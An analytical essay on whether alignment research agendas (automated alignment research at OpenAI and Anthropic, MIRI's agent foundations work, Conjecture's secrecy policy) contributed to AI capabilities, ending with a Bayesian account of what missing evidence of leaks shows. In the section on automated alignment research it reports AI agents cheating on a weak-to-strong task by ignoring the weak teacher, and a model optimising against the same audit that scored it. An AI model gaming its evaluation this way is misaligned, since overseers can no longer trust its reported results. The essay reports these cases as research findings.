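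Leike had argued for automating alignment research since March 2022. He thought the field had more promising ideas than people to pursue them, so automation would let it turn money into research. He also thought it was easier to recognise a good idea than to have one, so a researcher could ask a model for a hundred proposals and keep the best.

Jan Leike told Daniel Filan in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that he wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. If AI's share took almost no time, the same staff could do 100 times as much research at 99% and 1,000 times as much at 99.9%.

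### Warnings and replies

Leike himself gave an early version of the warning in the same March 2022 post, writing that a system suited to alignment research might be close in design to one that speeds up AI more than it speeds up alignment. Because most of the hours in the two fields are spent on similar work, he thought companies might already be automating machine learning research by the time an AI contributed much to alignment.

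In early 2023 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how much an assistant built for OpenAI's alignment team would speed up the rest of the company, and thought it very unlikely that anyone could build one that was useful for alignment but not for AI research in general. After the July announcement, Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, described the plan as building human-level general AI in four years and then telling it to solve alignment. Habryka was willing to bet that the team's work would soon look commercially useful.

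In 2023 Soares made the plainest claim about order, predicting that AI systems would be able to help with capabilities long before they could help with alignment. He also doubted that they would want to help with alignment by the time they could. His prediction could come true even if OpenAI had never formed the team, whereas the forum critic worried that the plan itself would speed up capabilities.

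Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, had already replied to such objections. He said that automated machine learning research would happen anyway, because researchers would obviously try it once it became feasible, and that alignment teams could concentrate on the tasks that helped them most. He also noted that the computing power used in AI had doubled about every 3.4 months, while efficiency had doubled only every 16 months. He took this to suggest that research contributed less to progress than spending did, but he didn't put much weight on the argument, since a single discovery could break the trend.

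By the time he spoke to Filan, he had a clearer plan for dividing the work. He expected the wider field to automate writing and running experiments, while his team would automate the rest, such as deciding which experiments would improve the supervision of strong models. He added that if alignment and capabilities research got equal help, alignment would benefit more because it was the smaller field.

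That argument needs an extra assumption. If 100 alignment researchers and 2,000 capabilities researchers all become ten times as productive, the ratio of alignment work to capabilities work is still one to twenty. Alignment research speeds up more than capabilities research only if additional work achieves less in the larger field, as Christiano believes it does.

AI may also help alignment and capabilities research unequally. Suppose it makes engineering ten times as fast but speeds up nothing else, and that engineering takes up half of alignment research and 80% of capabilities research. Alignment research would then go about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.05)), and capabilities research about 3.6 times as fast (1/(0.2 + 0.08)). The shares are invented, but the calculation shows why Leike's team would have had to automate the harder half of alignment research, the part that isn't engineering.

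### What AI does for a company's own research

The fullest public figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026.

| Measure | Earlier result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that Claude wrote | low single digits (before February 2025) | more than 80% (May) |
| Code added per engineer per day | 1 (the 2024 level) | 8 (second quarter) |
| Speed-up of a program that trains a small model | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April) |
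| Claude's next step judged better than the researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April) |

The first two rows measure quantity. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

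The third row comes from a controlled test. Claude repeatedly rewrites and times a working program, trying to make it run faster without failing a set of correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. The starting program left a lot of room for improvement, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times as fast.

For the last row, the company found 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and gone off on an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared that suggestion with the researcher's choice. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

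More output doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Engineers at Anthropic now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and experiments still need computing power. But the figures leave little doubt that AI was speeding up AI development by 2026.

### What AI does for alignment research

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents one of the problems Leike's team had worked on at OpenAI. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, was one of the researchers. The problem is to train a strong model using only the unreliable labels of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The team measured the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

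share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's score after learning from the weak one, "teacher" is the weak model's score, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher score is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, recovering 0.23 of the gap brings the student score to 64.6%, and recovering 0.97 brings it to 79.4%.

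Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work and a cost of about $18,000. They did much better when people gave each one a different starting direction.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, although another of their methods failed on programming. When the team tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated. In the mathematics task, for example, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, which let them ignore the weak teacher.

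In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner went on to use AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). Five agents at a time proposed training methods for small open models, tested each with about half an hour of training, and shared their results. The team rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The best methods closed part of the gap to a perfect safety score, from 26% for flattery to 96% for exploiting loopholes in a task. They also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models.

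The agents beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which people had made proposals. The comparison favored the agents, because each person had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it did, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Unlike in April, giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten chosen problems. The researchers didn't check whether the improvement would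 last through further reinforcement learning.

### Which came first

Going by the public dates, AI helped with engineering first, by a little over a year. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and its engineers began adding more code that year. AI's first strong result on an alignment problem came in April 2026.

The gap is less clear than it looks from those dates. Alignment researchers also write code, so they got the same help at the same time. Anthropic says the April project was its first published demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish, which would put alignment first for that kind of work. But a company has good reason to publish an alignment result and keep a capabilities result secret. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence on automated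 AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

The results also measure different things. Researchers can test directly whether a program trains a model faster, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research has no such test, and that people's judgement of it may be flawed. AI could then produce a convincing but wrong safety case, even without trying to deceive anyone. The agents did well in April and August because people had first turned alignment problems into tasks that could be scored, and far more ready-made scores exist for capabilities.

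AI did badly at both kinds of work when it had no score to aim at. In his newsletter *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Clark describes a study in which a team gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other on noticing when data no longer resemble a model's training data. The original researchers graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, criticising the poorly motivated experiments, lack of any new contribution and impenetrable writing. The team concluded that the agents could handle the engineering but couldn't produce original research good enough for a leading conference.

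Chen and colleagues expect the difference in feedback to matter more as models improve. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short. But some failures may appear only when a model works for days, and researchers would need many long runs to see them reliably. Alignment could then keep improving, though more slowly than capabilities.

In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. The four years OpenAI had allowed for the problem end in mid-2027.

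Soares therefore correctly predicted that AI would help capabilities work before alignment work, as Leike had the year before. Whether it did so "long before" is unclear, because that depends on what counts as help. If making a small model less prone to flattery counts, the delay was about a year and a half. Soares would probably call that superficial, in which case AI has not yet helped alignment work in the sense he meant.

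### Why companies automated their research

OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left and months before coding agents began to change how AI companies worked. The agents became good at programming because customers pay for it, and a company that sells a programming assistant will naturally use it itself.

Companies have also openly pursued automated research as a goal in itself. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic says it is automating alignment research so that safety work can keep up "as AI begins to build itself", which implies that it thinks automated capabilities research is setting the pace. Its alignment agents were also ordinary Claude models, so this alignment research drew on capabilities work.

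On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, according to Fortune (2026), including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the text, which Clark reproduces, the signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

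The statement is evidence that competition drives the work, and it comes from people in a position to know. It isn't neutral, because blaming competition makes each company look less responsible for its own choices. But nothing in it suggests that companies began automating research to solve alignment.

The forum critic feared that AI assistants would speed up the rest of a company, and they did, but not because of the agenda. Leike was right that the speedup would happen anyway, but as the critic pointed out at the time, that doesn't make it safe.

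### What a leak would look like

The agenda may still have contributed to capabilities. In 2023 Leike accepted that some of his team's work, such as using AI to help people supervise AI, would be commercially useful immediately, though he expected that most of it would not. CriticGPT, which he helped develop and which helps people find bugs, supports Habryka's prediction, but it is far from automating research.

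The newer alignment agents could speed up capabilities work more directly. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and most of it isn't specific to safety. Someone could replace the safety tests with tests of mathematics or programming and have the agents look for ways to make a model stronger. A reliable way to train a strong model from poor labels would also help companies teach models skills for which they lack good data. The failure on Sonnet 4 suggests that nobody has such a method yet.

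Company records could show whether capabilities teams adopted these tools, and whether they already had similar ones. Anthropic probably did, because its test of making training code faster uses much the same cycle of proposing, running and scoring. Claude was taking that test in May 2025, almost a year before the first alignment agents appeared.

The later careers of Superalignment staff would also be evidence of whether the plan sped up capabilities. OpenAI used the Superalignment announcement to recruit machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment. If many of them later used what they had learned on the alignment team to build automated researchers for capabilities teams, the plan would have helped capabilities work through its staff. If they went back to the jobs they would have had anyway, recruiting them probably made little difference.

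A survey would be an easier way to check whether AI helped capabilities work first. Anthropic surveyed people from across its research teams but gave one median for all of them. If it repeated the survey with each new model and reported separate figures for alignment and capabilities researchers, the results would show which group was getting more help and whether the gap was closing.

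## Agent foundations: what secret work and missing examples can show

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, reasoning and agency are. It is the alignment agenda furthest from the engineering of today's models, and there is no well-known case of it making one of them more capable. But MIRI, which did much of the work, has kept most of its results private since 2018, partly because it feared that publishing them would help advance AI capabilities. The lack of examples is therefore reasonable evidence that the published work has done little for capabilities so far, but it is almost no evidence about the private work.

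### Logical induction

Most theories of rational choice place the decision-maker outside the world it is reasoning about, like a player looking down at a chessboard. A real AI system is a small part of the world and may have to reason about itself. MIRI published its first research agenda on such problems in 2014. MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, deals with how to reason about questions one hasn't had time to work out.

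Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The trillionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, so this reasoner would already know it. A person who hasn't done the calculation should presumably give it a 10% chance of being a 7. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, said that a few years earlier nobody could have written down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle.

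Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues provided one in 2016. They treated probabilities as prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true. A price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The traders are computer programs, and the prices must be set so that no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

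Suppose a market sells shares for 20 cents each, and each share pays $1 if a particular distant digit of pi is a 7. A trader who sells 1,000 of these shares, each on a different digit, collects $200 and eventually pays out about $100, because about one in ten of the digits is a 7. The trader could repeat this forever unless the price fell towards 10 cents. In a market that meets the condition, prices must therefore become sensible probabilities for digits that nobody has calculated yet. They must also come to reflect any other pattern that a fast program could exploit.

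The method is a long way from usable software. It has to simulate an ever-growing list of traders and search for prices at which they can't profit as a group. Even for a modest set of statements, this would take far too long to be practical, whereas a neural network produces answers in seconds. The method does guarantee good probabilities, which a neural network doesn't, but only eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes.

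MIRI still worried about leaks. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled that the group "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. It had taken similar care with timeless decision theory, an account of how an agent should choose that was even further from engineering. Andrew Critch, one of Garrabrant's co-authors, later included a similar worry about theories of bounded rationality in his 2020 list with Krueger.

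### Why MIRI stopped publishing

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first prominent AI research organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly.

The policy covered agent foundations and a newer line of work. In 2017 MIRI had started writing software to explore new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent trains a neural network by gradually adjusting its weights. MIRI wanted methods that were as widely useful but much easier to understand and align. It didn't expect them to match machine learning for speed or ease of use, and Soares said they wouldn't be sorting cat pictures any time soon.

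Soares had other reasons for secrecy besides fear of leaks. He thought MIRI was in a hurry and would make discoveries sooner if its researchers didn't have to explain and defend their intuitions to outsiders. He also thought outsiders would lose little. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations, and thought most scientists could reasonably wait for the condensed version. He wrote that machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction and weren't supposed to, because its purpose was to make MIRI less confused.

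Another reason was that the fear of leaks inhibited the thinking of MIRI's own researchers. Some had noticed themselves avoiding ideas before they had considered how those ideas might help capabilities. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea straight away and assess the danger only if they wanted to publish it. Soares thought this helped even when the worry turned out to be silly.

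He used two analogies to explain how a successful theory of alignment might or might not speed up AI capabilities. The first was interval arithmetic, which calculates with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number. Given a quantity between 3.9 and 4.1, it gives a square root between 1.97 and 2.03. This protects engineers from rounding errors larger than they had assumed, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, it would be best to publish them as widely as possible.

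The second analogy was probability theory. Knowing it isn't enough to build a program that recognises cats, and an engineer can build one without thinking much about probability. But probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. If MIRI's discoveries were similar, publishing them might do more harm than good.

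Soares called it "quite plausible" that, if the research largely succeeded, the concepts needed for alignment would also help capabilities, but he didn't say this was likely. He thought leaking them would matter less if deep learning was already close to producing powerful AI, because new concepts would have little time to influence the field. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, so he didn't want a policy that was safe only if powerful AI came soon.

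### What happened to the private research

Secrecy soon made MIRI's progress hard to judge. Garrabrant predicted how much progress MIRI would make in five areas of agent foundations during 2018, and later scored the published results. They matched his predictions in two areas and fell short in three. In the study of how an agent can model a world that contains it, he had expected "modest" progress and found it "limited". But MIRI wrote in its review of the year that more of the research had stayed private than he expected, so the low scores could mean either that the work had gone badly or that MIRI had published less of it. MIRI made no public predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell what it would disclose.

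At the end of 2019 MIRI described steady progress on its newer research directions but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this research had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. Progress had been too slow given how soon they thought powerful AI might arrive. Soares wasn't sure whether MIRI had done the work badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the project or moved to different experiments.

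Work on agent foundations continued. In 2020 MIRI's researchers published Cartesian frames, a theory in which the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one describes the situation. They also published work on infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner considers.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, and began seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and had found politicians and the public more receptive than expected. By the autumn of 2026 this work was getting attention in Washington. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* relays Soares's account of a meeting that began with one member of Congress and eventually drew about six, who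 asked how much time was left and what to do.

MIRI's warning was therefore never properly tested. Soares worried about what might follow from a successful theory of alignment, and MIRI didn't produce one. Progress in AI since 2018 has also come overwhelmingly through deep learning, where he thought a leak would matter less. The absence of a leak shouldn't count as a failed prediction, but nothing confirms the warning either.

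The published work provides a better test because outsiders could use it. Soares wrote in 2018 that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction or functional decision theory, a successor to timeless decision theory. Eight years later, there is no well-known example of a leading model that depends on either. None of the advances discussed in earlier sections needed them, and RLHF, expert iteration and the designs that compete with the transformer all have other origins. The verdict on whether the published work contributed to capabilities is therefore "not seen".

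This point is somewhat stronger now that logical induction has been public for about ten years, since Soares said it was very hard to know which ideas might follow five or ten years after an insight. A thorough search of the papers that cite logical induction would be better evidence than the lack of a famous example, because a small improvement to a learning algorithm might not attract much notice. Ten years may also be too short a time to judge by, since probability theory took far longer than that to be used in machine learning.

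Logical induction hasn't visibly made any leading model safer either. That fits the view that alignment and capabilities need the same knowledge, because a theory too abstract to help one would be too abstract to help the other. It also fits the interval arithmetic analogy, in which the theory would never help capabilities. The two views would have different implications only if someone found a practical way to use the theory to make models safer.

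### What secrecy cost MIRI

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, would get less feedback and would have less to show donors. Outsiders would miss insights that could have helped them, and keeping secrets would take time and strain relationships. He still expected research to go faster overall.

The recruitment figures are hard to interpret. MIRI wanted to add ten research staff by the end of 2019 and gained three in 2018, but most of 2018 came before the announcement. It later expected to reach six to eight. MIRI said people left in 2020 because the research had changed direction.

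MIRI continued to attract funding. It raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12% less than in 2017, when a boom in cryptocurrency had brought in unusually large gifts. In 2020 it had received about $6.4 million by late December and decided not to hold a formal fundraiser. But Open Philanthropy gave about two thirds of the 2020 total, up from a little over a quarter in 2018. Secrecy may have made MIRI more dependent on large donors, because they can ask to hear about private work, while small donors have to rely on what is public. The figures can't show whether it did, because Open Philanthropy could also have had other reasons to give more.

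The effect on outsiders is clearest in the comments under Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*. A doctoral student working on how to limit what AI agents do said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's private discoveries, though he understood the decision. Another commenter worried about people who might join the field in five years and would need MIRI's work to learn how to think about these problems. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe.

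A third commenter's criticism shows the kind of feedback MIRI could lose through secrecy. He pointed out that MIRI used "optimisation" both for finding the lowest or highest value of a mathematical function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. He thought the two had little in common and that treating them as one caused needless confusion. Whether or not he was right, he could make the point only because MIRI had published a general description of its research. Outsiders could not have found a similar problem in the details MIRI kept private.

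Secrecy could have contributed to two of the three causes Soares suggested for the failure, though he didn't list secrecy itself. Outsiders might have noticed a flaw in the theory or a mistake in how MIRI was pursuing it. They might also have wasted months of its time with objections based on misunderstandings, which is what Soares wanted to avoid. No similar group was doing the same work in public, so the effect of secrecy on the research remains unclear.

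When MIRI announced the policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it would at least generate data about the consequences. It has produced less data than he might have hoped, because although MIRI was candid about the failure, other organisations can't tell whether secrecy prevented any harm unless they see the technical details.

### Conjecture's policy

Conjecture went further in July 2022 by publishing its rules for keeping secrets. *Internal Infohazard Policy* uses "infohazard" to mean information that would bring advanced AI closer if it spread. The company said its staff were certain to come across such information while doing alignment research.

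Every project was secret, private or public. A secret project had a written list of the people who knew about it, and a private one could be shared with named groups. Publishing a private project required the agreement of everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, could see everything. Anybody who deliberately broke the rules would lose their job.

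Conjecture explained the lists with arithmetic. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all do so is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%. This assumes that people leak independently, but it shows why a secret known to a whole company is unlikely to last.

The policy covered published methods as well as new discoveries. Staff weren't to reveal that Conjecture was using, or even interested in using, a published method for training networks faster, because that could draw attention to the method. The precaution makes sense if attention is what turns an obscure paper into a popular technique. It also means an outsider looking for a leak would find very little.

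Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (November 2022) listed publishing the policy among the company's early activities. Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules and then find it easier to trust one another with sensitive work. By mid-2023, it said that many had supported the idea but none had publicly committed to a similar policy. Anthropic has described a formal review that weighs a publication's benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, though it has published fewer details than Conjecture.

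In 2023, outside critics said they couldn't judge Conjecture's main research plan, which was to build AI that reasons in human-like steps, because the company was withholding the details. They also worried that staff who knew only about their own projects couldn't tell whether the company was making AI more dangerous. Conjecture had presented its policy as a way to be accountable and promised to review it every quarter with the whole team. But those reviews were internal, so outsiders had to trust Leahy's judgement.

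In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. He and Soares, who led the two organisations best known for secrecy about alignment research, have turned to persuading governments. Their secrecy policies therefore ended up protecting research that they no longer considered the best hope, though this doesn't show that the policies failed to prevent leaks.

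### How much silence should change one's mind

Suppose 100 alignment agendas each have a 20% chance of causing a serious leak, so about 20 of them do. If all 100 publish their work and outsiders notice half of the leaks, about 10 of the 90 agendas with no reported leak will still have caused one. Hearing nothing about an agenda therefore lowers the chance that it caused a leak from 20% to about 11%.

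If 100 agendas are secret and 20 of them leaked, outsiders might notice only 5% of the leaks, or one. The other 99 agendas would look harmless, but 19 of them would also have leaked. Hearing nothing about an agenda would then lower the chance that it leaked only from 20% to about 19%.

The general formula is

chance of a leak, given silence = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

where p is the chance of a leak before looking at the evidence and d is the chance that outsiders would have noticed one. The table adds somebody who starts out much more worried. It assumes that nobody reports a leak that didn't happen.

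| Chance of noticing a leak | Starting at 20% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 13% |
| 50% | 11% | 43% |
| 5% | 19% | 59% |

Both people end up fairly confident that there wasn't a leak if leaks are easy to notice, but they disagree almost as much as before if leaks are hard to notice. Much of the dispute about capability leaks is like the bottom row. A sceptic says that nobody can name an example, and a worrier answers that nobody would be able to. Both can be right, and if they are, the lack of examples shouldn't have changed either person's mind much.

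Anyone who argues that a leak would be invisible should explain why, and should accept that where the work and its uses are public, finding no sign of a leak is evidence against one. Failing to find a leak also doesn't make an invisible one more likely than it was before anyone looked.

Secrecy also lowers the starting probability of a leak, because engineers can't use an idea they have never heard of. If keeping an agenda private cuts that probability from 20% to 4%, the lack of a known leak lowers it only to 3.8%, so nearly all of the reassurance comes from knowing that the work stayed private. That reassurance is weaker if people leave, because they take what they learned with them, and ideas carried this way leave no citation. Some of MIRI's staff left in 2020.

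Following a warning can also make it impossible to test. If MIRI was right that its ideas were dangerous, keeping them private would have stopped them from speeding up AI capabilities, which also wouldn't have happened if it was wrong. The lack of a speedup therefore can't show whether the caution was justified. The same is true when a researcher quietly drops a project after reading a warning. Records of past predictions are therefore somewhat unfair to people whose advice others followed.

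Independent discovery could help show whether MIRI's secrecy was necessary. Soares noted that the longer MIRI waited to release a finding, the more likely somebody else was to find it. If another group published the same idea and engineers used it to build stronger models, MIRI could use its private notes to show that its fear had been justified. If the idea was published and nobody in machine learning cared, that would be evidence that the secrecy had been unnecessary.

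### Which agendas are easier to check

The chance of noticing a leak depends on what both alignment and capabilities researchers publish. Interpretability researchers publish most of their findings, and the H3 and Hyena papers named the work that inspired them. Published agent foundations work is also close to the 50% case, or better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could in theory be using it without saying so, but a mathematical idea that made training much more efficient would probably have attracted other users, including developers such as DeepSeek that describe their methods in detail. The estimate should be lower for small gains, and for influence through intuitions and careers.

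Iterated amplification is an intermediate case because only part of the relevant work is public. The proposal and its experiments are published, and so is the method behind R1, but OpenAI has said little about the origins of o1. The influence of evaluations can also be partly hidden, since a company might use a published test to choose between training methods and never mention it.

Automated alignment research is closer to the 5% case, because the capabilities teams most likely to reuse its tools work at the same companies as the alignment researchers. The same is true of new ways to use human feedback or a model's internal signals in training. RLHF was easy to notice in 2022 because OpenAI published a paper about it and then released a famous product. A company that made a similar discovery today might not publish the method or explain why its next model was better. OpenAI wrote in its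 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and competition has since given companies another reason for secrecy.

MIRI's private work is the closest to the 5% case, so the verdict on whether it leaked is "cannot be told". A leak seems unlikely because MIRI considered the work a failure and had never aimed to match machine learning on speed. But a method that fails as a foundation for safe AI could still contain something useful to engineers.

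MIRI could reduce the uncertainty without publishing everything. It could let a few outside researchers, including someone who trains large models, read the notes from 2017 to 2020 and compare them with methods that have become common since. The researchers could then report how many of MIRI's private ideas others have rediscovered and whether any proved useful. If the notes contained nothing useful for capabilities, MIRI would have little reason to keep them private, and other researchers could learn why the approach failed. Conjecture could do the same with its secret projects while the people who worked on them still remember the details.

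Organisations that want to keep secrets in future could prepare for such a check by publishing a digital fingerprint of each private document, a short code calculated from the text that doesn't reveal its contents. If they released the document years later, anyone could confirm that it hadn't changed since the fingerprint was published. Readers could then trust the date and wording of a warning attached to a secret idea.

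AI companies could help most by saying where their methods came from. They could list the research behind each major model two years after its release, which would reveal little of use to competitors who had moved on by then. The lists would need to include ideas the companies tried and rejected, because listing only successes would make alignment research look more useful to capabilities than it was. If outsiders could trust the lists to reveal nine in ten leaks, an agenda that never appeared on them would move from the bottom row of the table to the top.
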